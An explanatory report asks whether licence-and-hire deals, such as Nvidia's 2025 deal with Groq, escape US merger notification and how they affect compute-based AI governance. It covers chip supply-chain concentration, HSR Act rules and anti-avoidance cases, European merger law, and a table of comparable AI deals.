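# Do Licence-and-Hire Deals That Avoid Merger Review Weaken Compute-Based AI Governance?

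## What is compute-based AI governance, and why would a chip deal matter to it?

Compute-based AI governance uses computer chips, the data centres that hold them and access to both to see, limit or steer what AI developers do. Governments can attempt this because a few companies design and make nearly all the chips that run advanced AI. On 24 December 2025 the largest designer, the American company Nvidia, licensed technology from a smaller rival, Groq, and hired Groq's founder, president and other staff. Nvidia did not buy Groq and made no merger filing. Groq still runs its cloud service, but The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026) suggests that Groq may no longer be able to compete as it did.

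Governments that want to oversee AI through chips therefore have one fewer strong independent chip designer to deal with. Whether this makes oversight easier or harder depends on what compute is, who supplies it, and how chips give regulators leverage over AI companies.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. In training, a large cluster of chips processes a huge amount of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In inference, chips run the finished model to answer a user's question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a developer trains a model once and then serves millions of people with it, so inference can use more compute in total.

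Inference's share of compute varies by company. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates from three large companies. Amazon's cloud business put inference at 90% of its workload, Nvidia gave a range of 80% to 90%, and Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021 to inference. These figures include everyday services such as web search and speech recognition. Companies at the frontier of AI devote a larger share of their compute to research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that inference took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a smaller share in 2024. Futurum Research (2026), a consultancy, estimates that spending on infrastructure for inference was about a quarter of the total in 2022, equalled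 spending on training in 2024 and exceeded it in 2025.

Demand explains most of the shift. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens AI providers process is growing about tenfold a year, while what the world's chips can deliver is growing about 3.4 times a year. Agents, which are AI systems that work through a long task in many steps, add to the strain because each step includes a long record of the earlier ones. In Epoch's model, Nvidia's newest chips in service at the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second when each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when each had 128,000. Epoch calls its comparison of supply and demand highly uncertain, and supply has since picked up. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

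The way inference works also explains why anyone would design a chip for it alone. A chip first processes the whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer token by token, reading the model's weights from memory again for each one. Epoch's example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights that fill 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading the weights alone takes about 0.9 milliseconds per token, or nearly a second for a thousand-token answer. Hundreds of users served in the same step can share each read, but memory speed still limits this stage more than arithmetic does. A designer can therefore compete by moving data faster, without matching Nvidia's general-purpose chips on calculation. Groq designed its chips for inference.

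### The chip supply chain

An AI chip passes through several companies before a developer can use it. A design firm draws up the circuit, which takes thousands of engineers, years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars. Most AI chip designers, including Nvidia, own no factories, so they send the design to a foundry, a plant that makes chips for other companies. The foundry prints the circuit onto silicon with lithography machines. Memory makers supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor. Packaging joins and encloses the parts, and the finished chips go into data centres, whose owners use the computing power themselves or rent it out as a cloud service.

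The table lists the leading firms at each stage. The shares come from *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Most date from 2024 and 2025.

| Stage | Product | Dominant firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines that print circuits onto silicon | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that the newest chips require |
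| Fabrication | Chips made to other firms' designs | TSMC (Taiwan), with over 60% of contract manufacturing and about 90% for the most advanced chips |
| Memory | HBM for AI processors | SK Hynix (South Korea), with over half; Samsung and Micron are the other large makers |
| Packaging | Assembled and tested chips | ASE, Amkor, JCET and Tongfu for ordinary chips; TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly package advanced ones themselves |
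| Design | Circuit plans for AI processors | Nvidia (United States), with over 80% of graphics processors (GPUs) for AI |
| Cloud | Rented computing power | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with over 60% between them |

Some of these stages are chokepoints, meaning that so few firms supply them that a government can control what passes through. New firms rarely enter. *Compute and Antitrust* (Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua, Verfassungsblog, 2022) puts the cost of an advanced chip plant at around $10 billion and the building time at several years. The firms are also in different countries and answer to different governments. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government publication with an interest in stressing the island's importance, puts Taiwan's share of the global foundry market above 78%.

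Chip design is less concentrated than lithography or fabrication. Nvidia's share falls to a little over 60%, by Epoch AI's count, when measured across all AI computing power, because Google and Amazon design their own chips. But Google and Amazon have mostly offered those chips only through their own clouds. An AI developer that wanted an alternative to Nvidia from a firm independent of the large clouds had to look to AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, or to start-ups with little market share, of which Groq was among the most credible.

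Cloud companies matter to governance because they own the chips that AI developers rent. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, so a regulator who wanted to know what they were doing could ask their cloud providers.

### Four properties and three capacities

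Sastry and colleagues gave the first full statement of why governments might want to work through this chain. The nineteen authors, who came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, disagreed about which policies would be wise, but they agreed on how compute compares with the data, algorithms and skilled people that an AI model also needs. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public, but nobody can copy a chip that way. The paper bases its case for compute on four properties.

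Compute is detectable because training and serving advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and draw as much power as a town. One Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips would use more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. But an owner might hide a data centre underground, and finding the building does not reveal which models run inside it.

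Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and because a chip busy with one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time. Excluding people from an idea is much harder, as the US government's failed attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s illustrates.

Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and measure their operations per second, their memory and how fast they exchange data. Finally, the supply of compute is concentrated, for the reasons in the table above. Sastry and colleagues give this concentration special weight because chips are easier to find, count and withhold when there are few suppliers.

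The paper rates talent much lower on the same test, with a low score for quantifiability and only medium scores for the other three properties. It also notes that civil liberties rightly limit what governments can do about where people work. Belfield and Hua had earlier pointed out that an authority can order a company to sell a data centre as a remedy, but transferred employees may leave. A deal that moves a design licence and a team of engineers therefore involves the inputs that governments find hardest to track, even when the eventual product is a chip.

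From the four properties Sastry and colleagues derive three capacities that compute can give a regulator.

Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. A simple way to gain it is to estimate capabilities from public information about hardware, as Epoch AI now does routinely. It tracks the construction of large data centres through satellite images and building permits, and combines companies' power disclosures with financial filings to estimate how much compute each leading developer uses. Its central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 was the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. For Google DeepMind it was 1.6 million, but with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and the rest of the company. Mandatory reporting would narrow such ranges. The United States briefly had a version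 of it in Executive Order 14110, which from October 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Monitoring only the leading developers would still miss much of the world's AI compute, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of it at the end of 2025.

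Allocation means distributing compute to influence which AI systems get built and by whom. The most prominent current example is US export controls, which have restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. CEPA, a think tank, argues that such controls work best when they are updated regularly and that limits written in 2023 are out of date for 2026 hardware.

Enforcement, the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule, is the least developed of the three. The nearest working example is in the private sector, where many cloud providers run software that enforces rules inside their own data centres and can cut off a customer. Sastry and colleagues sketch a scheme for the state in which a small co-processor on each AI chip would hold a digitally signed licence that the regulator would renew from time to time. If the licence lapsed, the chip would slow down or stop. They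 add that the chip's producer could administer the scheme. It would then matter a great deal who that producer was and whether it cooperated. They also warn that hackers could use a remote off switch against the chips' owners, and they would reserve it for cases where the expected harm is extreme.

Barnett and Scher (2025) take the idea furthest in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards human extinction as the likely result of current AI development. They call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI worldwide, with controls on specialised chips as a central part. Yet they list the viability of compute governance among their open research questions.

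Inference is one good reason for that caution. Sastry and colleagues based their case mainly on training, which needs many chips in one place for a long time. Serving a popular model also takes thousands of chips, but a single copy may need only a few dozen, and a stolen or freely released model can run almost anywhere. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. As inference takes up more of the world's compute, oversight of training alone covers a shrinking part of what AI systems do, and the makers of inference chips become more important to any scheme that tries to cover the rest.

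### Two rival hypotheses

Sastry and colleagues argue that a concentrated supply chain makes compute easier to govern. They also worry about concentrated power, and warn that corporations may try to capture the bodies that regulate compute. In 2024 they saw no sign that suppliers were using their position for political ends, but thought this could change. A deal like Nvidia's with Groq could make compute easier to govern while also adding to the concentration of power that worries them.

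One hypothesis is that chips are easier to regulate when fewer companies supply them. If one company designs most inference chips, a government can deal with that company alone to register the chips, restrict their sale or require a security feature in each one, and customers cannot avoid the rule by buying from a rival designer.

The opposing hypothesis is that a dominant supplier becomes harder to regulate. A government may hesitate to pressure its only chip supplier, and may come to depend on that company for the technical knowledge needed to write the rules.

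Both hypotheses hold only if the deal changed who supplies inference chips. It is unclear whether it did, because the OECD's survey found that no start-up designing specialist AI chips had yet won a significant share of the market.

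## How does a licence-and-hire deal work, and why does it escape merger notification?

Nvidia obtained Groq's chip design and core engineers without a merger filing because US law requires companies to report purchases of shares and assets, and in legal terms Nvidia purchased neither. Lawyers often call this kind of deal a reverse acquihire. In an ordinary acquihire, a company buys a whole start-up mainly to get its employees. In the reverse version, it hires the employees directly, licenses the technology and leaves the start-up with its existing owners. *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026), by the law firm Torys, describes how a method of salvaging failed start-ups became one that global technology companies use for multibillion-dollar deals.

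### From licence to payout

The licence gives the buyer the right to use the start-up's technology. It is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using the technology and license it to others. Buyers in early acquihires often abandoned the start-up's code. According to *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, in the antitrust newsletter Competition on the Merits, a licence matters more now because much of what a team knows is built into code, tools and algorithms that belong to the start-up.

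The buyer pays the start-up a licence fee and offers jobs to the founders and engineers it wants. Each person has to accept individually, since a company cannot sell its staff. Buyers therefore usually structure pay to discourage people from leaving early, for example by giving them shares in instalments over several years.

The start-up then passes on most of the fee. Alexandros Kazimirov explains in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the money cashes out the venture capital investors, buys back employees' shares and keeps the remaining company running for a while. The start-up also promises not to sue the buyer for poaching its staff. Without that promise, the buyer could face claims that the engineers had broken their contracts or taken trade secrets.

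The deal leaves an independent company with some cash and its own technology, but without most of the people who built it. The company may keep an existing service going, as Groq does with its cloud business, or it may close. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice share responsibility for US merger control. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), they describe some of these deals as leaving the start-up intact "but not competitively viable".

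In a hypothetical deal, Larch, a chip start-up with 200 employees, grants a non-exclusive licence to a large company, Oak, for $1 billion. Oak hires 150 of the employees, including the founders, and promises them $200 million in Oak shares over four years. Larch keeps $100 million to stay in business and distributes the other $900 million to its shareholders in proportion to their stakes.

| Recipient | Stake in Larch | Share of the licence fee | Oak shares over four years |
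|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investors | 60% | $540 million | None |
| Founders | 20% | $180 million | $80 million |
| Other staff who join Oak | 15% | $135 million | $120 million |
| Staff who stay at Larch | 5% | $45 million | None |
| Larch itself | – | $100 million | None |
| Total | 100% | $1 billion | $200 million |

Real payouts are more complicated, because venture investors often hold preferred shares that entitle them to their money first. But the investors do about as well as they would have if Oak had bought Larch for $1 billion, so they have little reason to object. The staff who stay have more to lose, because although they receive their $45 million, they now work for a company that has lost three-quarters of its people.

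### What US companies must report

The HSR Act (15 U.S.C. § 18a) applies when one company acquires "voting securities or assets" of another above a set value. Both companies must then notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and wait 30 days before closing. If either agency demands more documents during that time, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies supply them.

The minimum deal value for notification was $126.4 million when Nvidia made its deal with Groq. It is $133.9 million for deals that close on or after 17 February 2026 (Greenfield, Schneider and colleagues, 2026, *2026 HSR Threshold*). Company size also matters for deals worth up to $535.5 million. One side generally needs sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million, according to Steptoe & Johnson's *FTC’s 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds*. Above $535.5 million, the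 companies must file whatever their size. If Oak bought Larch's shares for $1 billion, it would have to file.

Oak's licence does not count towards these thresholds. The FTC's staff take the position that granting a non-exclusive patent or trademark licence is not the acquisition of an asset. They look at what the owner gives up, so an exclusive licence counts as an asset only if it excludes even the company that grants it, meaning that Larch itself could no longer use the technology. Exclusivity for one territory or one type of use can be enough. Larch keeps all its rights, so by this reasoning Oak has acquired nothing that the Act covers, whatever the price.

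Hiring the staff does not require notification either, because an employment contract is neither a voting security nor an asset of the old employer, and the employee can leave. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an analysis by a commercial law firm, confirms that the HSR Act does not apply to hiring, even of key personnel. A licence and a set of hires can therefore together come close to a takeover, even though each falls outside the Act.

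Licences are less securely outside the notification rules than hiring is. Their current treatment is a staff position, and the agencies are already considering whether to change the rules on it. Hiring is further from the Act's wording, but Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has stressed that no single rule determines when a deal for talent becomes a reportable acquisition.

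### The rule against avoidance

Under section 801.90 of the HSR rules (16 CFR), the agencies disregard any device that companies use for the purpose of avoiding the HSR Act, and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. The FTC (2010) gives the example of an owner who sells a chain of twenty hardware shops to one buyer through five contracts of $12 million each, on five successive days, so that every contract stays below the notification threshold. The rule treats the five contracts as a single sale.

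The government's cases under the rule resemble that example. In the 1980s, several investors had an investment bank buy shares in companies for them and agreed to take the shares over later. One of them, Donald Trump, agreed in 1988 to pay $750,000 to settle. In 2016 Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and one non-voting share in Toshiba's medical business, while a shell company held the voting shares. Canon made its HSR filing before it exercised the options but after it had paid Toshiba. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle.

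The most recent case, from July 2026, involved the heart-device maker Edwards Lifesciences. The FTC alleged that Edwards bought JC Medical, which had a heart-valve device in clinical trials, for $115 million, just under the $119.5 million filing threshold at the time, and invested $25 million in the seller as part of the same deal. Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and the seller $2 million, the largest combined penalty ever for a failure to file. Both denied wrongdoing.

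Lawyers disagree about whether the rule could apply to a licence-and-hire deal. After the Canon settlement, FTC staff wrote that they ask whether the benefit that motivated a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. They accepted that Toshiba might have had a legitimate aim in wanting the money before its financial year ended, but a legitimate aim is no defence if the benefit depends on the delay. This test would count against a buyer that chose a licence and job offers to close quickly, because the speed comes from not filing, but not against a buyer that wanted to leave behind an unprofitable product line.

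HSF Kramer argues that the staff's test is too simple. Companies may lawfully set a price just below the threshold expressly to avoid filing, because they really have bought less than the threshold amount. The firm reads the past cases as involving hidden agents, payment in full before clearance, or ownership that moved again afterwards, none of which is present in a licence-and-hire deal. Competition on the Merits adds that most companies would have chosen the same structure even without a filing duty. That is hard to reconcile with its own account that companies choose the structure mainly to close early and with certainty.

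The government's larger difficulty is the substance of the deal. In the earlier cases, the agencies ignored the form and found an ordinary purchase of shares. Oak's deal, even treated as a single transaction, is a non-exclusive licence and 150 job offers, so the agencies would have to persuade a court that Oak had in effect bought Larch's business. HSF Kramer concedes that this could succeed in some cases, for example if the start-up dissolved after granting the licence, since a licence that nobody else can use is exclusive in practice. Buyers therefore have a legal reason to leave the start-up with enough cash to keep operating.

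The fine would matter little to a buyer of Nvidia's size. The law sets a maximum for each day of violation, and the law firm Davis Polk, in *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR*, gives the current figure as $53,088. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing the inflation figure that the adjustment requires, as White House budget director Russell Vought (2026) explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. If a court found that Nvidia should have filed, and counted from 24 December 2025 to 5 December 2026, the calculation would be:

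346 days × $53,088 = $18,368,448

Published figures for the price range from $17 billion to $20 billion, so Nvidia's maximum penalty would be about 0.1% of what it paid. Groq could owe the same amount, bringing the total to nearly $37 million. Actual penalties also tend to be below the maximum. By the National Law Review's calculation, Edwards paid about $13,870 a day, around a quarter of the limit, and at that rate Nvidia would owe $4.8 million. The maximum daily rate is the same for every deal, so it is a heavier burden on small ones. Edwards and the seller together paid almost 9% of the FTC's valuation of their deal.

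Under the Act, a court can also order the companies to file and can grant other relief it finds appropriate. For a company that can easily pay the fine, such an order would be the more serious threat.

### Review after closing

The antitrust agencies can investigate and challenge a deal even if nobody had to report it, as WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) notes. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, whether or not the companies had to file. The HSR Act provides that the agencies' failure to act does not prevent a later case. Like the filing requirement, Section 7 covers only acquisitions of shares and assets, but courts have interpreted "assets" more broadly than the FTC's staff do for filing purposes. In *United States v. Columbia Pictures* (1960), a federal court in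 New York held that a company can acquire assets by licence.

Competition on the Merits concludes that commentators have greatly exaggerated the advantage of the structure. It argues that the agencies routinely review unreported deals and probably had teams examining the best-known AI deals. The buyer does gain an early closing, and the government then has a harder case to win. An agency can rely on predictions of harm before a merger, but afterwards judges can look at what happened to prices, output and innovation, and they are reluctant to condemn a deal if these have improved. The FTC's failed attempt to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, years after they closed, shows how difficult such a case can be.

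The newsletter also suggests that a licence-and-hire deal is easier to undo than a merger, because only people have moved and there are no factories to separate. Kazimirov's opposing account is more convincing. He notes that the authorities cannot use injunctions to restrict where employees work. A court could cancel Oak's licence, but it could not order the 150 engineers to return to Larch, and they would keep their knowledge. The timing of review therefore matters more than the newsletter implies.

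### How EU, UK and German law could apply

European merger law gives authorities more room to treat a licence and a group of hires as a single transaction. The EU Merger Regulation applies to a "concentration", which it defines as a lasting change of control over all or part of a business. A company can gain control by buying shares or assets, by contract or by any other means. Under the European Commission's guidance, what changes hands must be a business with a market presence and attributable turnover. A non-exclusive licence alone would probably fail that test, but a licence together with the team that ran the business might pass if the buyer took over the activity permanently.

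Even then, the EU requires notification only if the companies' turnover is high enough. At least two of them must each have EU turnover above €250 million, or above €100 million under an alternative test. A start-up with valuable technology but few customers will usually fall short, whatever the price of the deal.

Under UK law, the test for a merger is whether two enterprises have "ceased to be distinct", which happens when they come under common ownership or control. An enterprise can be just part of a business's activities, so a team and the know-how it needs to continue its work can count as one, even if the original company survives. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator, must also show a sufficient link to the UK, either through the target's UK turnover, which must be above £100 million, or through the companies' share of supply, a more flexible test that can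 catch a start-up with little revenue. Companies do not have to notify the CMA, but it can investigate on its own initiative. It generally has four months after a deal closes and becomes public to refer it for an in-depth inquiry.

Germany has a notification test based on price, designed for purchases of start-ups with low turnover. A deal worth more than €400 million can require notification if the target has substantial operations in Germany and the companies meet certain turnover conditions, which a large technology company easily satisfies. Oak's $1 billion fee would exceed the threshold even if Larch had no sales. But the deal must still be a concentration under German law, for example because the buyer obtains a substantial part of the target's assets. Larch's lawyers would argue that a company that keeps all its patents has not transferred a substantial part of its assets. The authority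 could reply that Larch's most important asset was a working team with the right to use its own designs.

### Scarce talent and the economics of hoarding it

Buyers have reasons for this structure other than avoiding a filing. Competition on the Merits puts most weight on speed, because a few months' delay can matter a great deal in AI. Skilled teams are also scarce, and a buyer that hires a whole team gets people who already work well together. A buyer that does not own the start-up also avoids its debts, lawsuits and unwanted products. In Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, a summary of a panel discussion, one speaker describes the deals as "coordinated hiring events" that leave those burdens behind.

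A buyer may also want to keep a team away from a competitor. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) uses an economic model to test whether this could happen even when the start-up is no threat. In the model, two equal firms compete in one market, and a start-up operates in an unrelated one. Each firm is either a good or a poor match for the start-up's team, and only that firm knows which. The first firm can make an offer. If the start-up refuses, the second firm can make one, and then the game ends.

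The model assumes that a good match raises the joint profit of buyer and start-up, while a poor match lowers it. It also assumes that a firm loses profit when its rival hires the team, and loses most when the rival is a good match.

A firm that is a poor match for a start-up's team might still buy it, as some invented figures show. Each firm earns 100 and the start-up earns 10. If a poorly matched firm takes over the team, it earns 105, which is less than the 110 that it and the start-up would earn separately. After paying the start-up 10, the firm has 95, a loss of 5. But if it does nothing and its rival turns out to be a good match, the rival will hire the team and the first firm's profit will fall to 80. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 20 multiplied by the probability that the rival is a good match, so the firm does better to buy once that probability exceeds one in four. In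 general, a poorly matched firm buys when the expected damage from its rival's purchase exceeds the joint profit that its own purchase destroys.

Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding. It wastes skills, because the engineers would have produced more at the start-up or at the other firm. The effect on consumers is less clear, since they lose the start-up's product but may benefit from a more efficient buyer. A ban on acquihires is most likely to help consumers when the chance of a good match is moderate. It would tend to hurt them when good matches are very unlikely, because a poorly matched firm then has little to fear and does not buy, or when they are very likely, because most purchases then put the team to good use.

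The result depends on firms discovering the start-up one after the other. Hoarding becomes less common if they bid at the same time, or if the start-up has strong bargaining power. Hoarding is most likely in markets with few competitors, especially where a dominant firm faces a challenger. In a version of the model with a second period and a possible recession, hoarding also leads to more hiring and sometimes to more layoffs.

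The model only partly fits Nvidia and Groq. It leaves out competition between buyer and start-up, but Kazimirov sees little doubt that Nvidia and Groq were direct competitors. The loss of a competitor would add to any waste of talent. The model also best describes young, little-known start-ups, and Groq was in its tenth year and valued at about $7 billion. Finally, the model covers purchases of whole companies, though Benkert and colleagues think that hiring a start-up's staff directly can have similar effects. They note that the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring from the AI start-up Inflection as a merger.

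Their distinction between technology and labour does apply to licence-and-hire deals. A firm that holds a technology it cannot use well can license it to a competitor that can, and both will gain. It cannot license its engineers, because it does not own them. The most it can do is pay them to stay. A rival chip designer could still ask Groq to license its design, but would have to develop it without most of the engineers who know it best.

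## Which AI model and chip companies have made such deals?

Microsoft made the first large licence-and-hire deal in AI in March 2024, with the chatbot developer Inflection. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia followed, and the Groq deal was one of the later ones. In *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, Hutchinson (2026) calls such a deal a "pracquisition" because the buyer gets practically everything an acquisition would bring.

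The table lists eleven deals up to December 2026. Nine concern AI models, or the data and software around them, and the other two, Nvidia's deals with Enfabrica and Groq, concern hardware. Meta's deal with Scale AI is a variant, since Meta bought a minority stake. Most prices come from press reports because the companies rarely published their terms.

| Date | Buyer and company | Price | Licence | People who moved | Remaining company |
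|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection | $650 million | Non-exclusive, for AI models | Almost all staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman | Independent; turned to business customers |
| June 2024 | Amazon, Adept | Undisclosed | AI models | Co-founders and much of the core engineering team | Independent, under new management |
| August 2024 | Google, Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive, for AI models | Co-founder Noam Shazeer and several key staff | Kept its chatbot service |
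| August 2024 | Amazon, Covariant | Undisclosed | Non-exclusive, for robotics models | Three founders and about a quarter of staff | Independent, under new management |
| June 2025 | Meta, Scale AI | About $14 billion | None reported; 49% stake | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and a small group | Independent; lost Google and OpenAI as customers |
| July 2025 | Google, Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive, for coding tools | Chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | Sold to Cognition within days |
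| September 2025 | Nvidia, Enfabrica | Over $900 million | Non-exclusive, for chip networking | Chief executive and other key staff | Unclear |
| December 2025 | Nvidia, Groq | $17–20 billion | Non-exclusive, for inference chips | Founder, president and other staff | Runs a cloud service; worth $3.5 billion in August 2026 |
| January 2026 | Google, Hume AI | Undisclosed | Non-exclusive, for voice technology | Chief executive and about seven engineers | Independent |
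| May 2026 | Google, Contextual AI | $80–100 million | AI technology | Over 20 researchers, including the chief executive | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Nvidia, Poolside | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Non-exclusive, for model-building software | 109 staff offered jobs | Independent, under its founders |

### Deals for models, data and software

Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to make legal claims over the mass hiring. Hutchinson cites an estimate by Kenn So, who writes about AI investment, that Inflection's earlier investors would get 1.5 times the $225 million they had put in, and later investors 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. That totals nearly $1.8 billion, far more than Microsoft paid. If the estimate is right, much of the money must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from funds that Inflection had raised but not spent.

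Investors in Adept, which was developing AI agents, did less well, getting back only the $414 million they had put in. In the Larch example, investors did about as well from the licence as they would have from a sale. Hutchinson thinks real investors usually do much worse, because the buyer spends more of its money on pay for the people it hires. Investors who joined late, at a high valuation, do worst.

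The licence itself mattered little in Google's deal with Character.AI. Google mainly wanted to bring back Noam Shazeer, a former Google researcher who had co-founded Character.AI. Google's AI staff told the Wall Street Journal that they did not know what it would do with the licensed technology. Hutchinson concludes that the fee was largely a way to pay off investors. She argues that such fees also protect the start-up's founders and directors, whom investors could otherwise accuse of neglecting their duties by walking out. A large fee lets the board present the deal as an ordinary sale of rights.

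Amazon took a smaller part of Covariant, which made software for warehouse robots, and hired about a quarter of its staff. Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools, nearly sold itself to OpenAI before Google hired its leaders and top researchers. Cognition, which makes a competing coding agent, then bought the rest of the business, including the product and most of the staff. Windsurf's product therefore stayed on the market, whereas an outright purchase by Google might have removed it.

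Meta instead bought 49% of the shares in Scale AI, which prepares the data that developers use to train models. The stake reportedly carried no votes, which kept it outside the HSR Act. Hutchinson considers this version friendlier to investors, since Meta now gains if Scale does well. Scale kept most of its staff, but its customers included Meta's competitors. Siegel Singh (2026) reports in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit*, an article for the Federation of American Scientists, that OpenAI and Google, Scale's largest client, ended their contracts because they feared that Meta would see their proprietary information.

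Google's two deals in 2026 were much smaller. In January it hired the head of Hume AI, whose models recognise emotion in voices, and acquired non-exclusive rights to some of the company's technology. The Decoder, a technology news site, calls that deal "a covert takeover with extra steps". In the same week, Google bought Common Sense Machines outright. That start-up had about twelve employees and was last valued at $15 million, so a purchase near that price would not have needed an HSR filing.

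The price of Google's deal with Contextual AI also casts doubt on whether avoiding merger review is the only motive. Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* (2026) puts it at $80 million to $90 million, and Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) at roughly $100 million. Both figures are below the $133.9 million filing threshold, so Google could have bought the whole company at that price without filing, though the owners might have asked for more. Google evidently wanted the researchers and the technology without the rest of the business, which supports Competition on the Merits' argument that buyers would often choose this structure even without a review to avoid.

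### Nvidia's purchase of a way to build models

Nvidia's deal with Poolside is the largest with a model company. Poolside develops AI for writing software, and its target customers include government and defence. Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the Model Factory, Poolside's internal system for building models. It also offered jobs to 109 people. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026), Poolside had fewer than 115 technical staff, so the offers went to at least 95% of them. The three founders are staying at Poolside, which intends to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027.

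Nvidia is separately investing $1 billion in the company at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money, which would give it a stake of about 7.7% (1 ÷ 13). That is a high valuation for a start-up that may have only a handful of engineers left. By comparison, Groq's investors valued what remained of that company at $3.5 billion after a much larger licence.

A shortage of compute pushed Poolside towards the deal. In late 2025 the company tried to raise $2 billion to secure a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, but it failed to do so within its six-week deadline and lost its chance at the cluster. It concluded that it could not keep up with the leading developers for long without more chips. Nvidia has no such shortage and plans to put Poolside's engineers to work on Nemotron, its family of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

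The deal makes the largest chip designer a more serious developer of models, competing with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among its biggest customers, but it does not change who supplies chips. The other eight deals in this group have little direct bearing on compute, except that they moved researchers to companies that already had plenty of it.

### Chips and the links between them

Enfabrica, which Nvidia approached in 2025, designed networking technology for AI data centres. A large model needs tens of thousands of chips working together as one computer, and Reuters explains that if the network between them is too slow, expensive processors sit idle. Enfabrica did not make AI processors, but it is relevant to compute governance because an independent maker of such technology could in principle help any chip designer build large clusters.

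CNBC's *Nvidia just spent over $900 million to hire Enfabrica CEO* (2025) first reported the deal on 18 September, about a week after it closed. Enfabrica's chief executive, Rochan Sankar, had already joined Nvidia, which paid in cash and shares. The trade publication StorageNewsletter found no official announcement and compared the deal to three earlier cases in which Nvidia had quietly absorbed storage software companies.

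Nvidia was already an investor in Enfabrica, which had raised about $260 million, so the price was roughly 3.5 times the total invested. Hutchinson says that investors and the staff who stayed behind received significantly less than they would have in a full purchase. Her claim is plausible, but it can't be checked because, as she notes, outsiders don't know how Nvidia divided the money between the licence fee and pay for its new employees.

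Three months later, Nvidia made its deal with Groq, which brought in a processor design. Together, the two hardware deals gave Nvidia technology for both inference chips and the network that connects chips.

### Rebellions, a chip designer that kept its team

In August 2026 Nvidia began talks with another designer of inference chips, the South Korean company Rebellions. Rebellions' chief executive, Sunghyun Park, met Nvidia's Jensen Huang in California to discuss a technical partnership, an investment or possibly a purchase. Dina (2026) wrote in *Nvidia is in talks with chip designer Rebellions* that a deal would be Nvidia's fourth of the same kind in under a year, after those with Enfabrica, Groq and Poolside.

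Rebellions, founded in 2020, was an established business. It had been mass-producing chips since 2023 and had customers in Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States. It had raised roughly $850 million from investors including the memory maker SK Hynix, Samsung's venture arm and the British chip designer Arm, and its latest valuation was around $2.3 billion. The Korean government had also invested directly.

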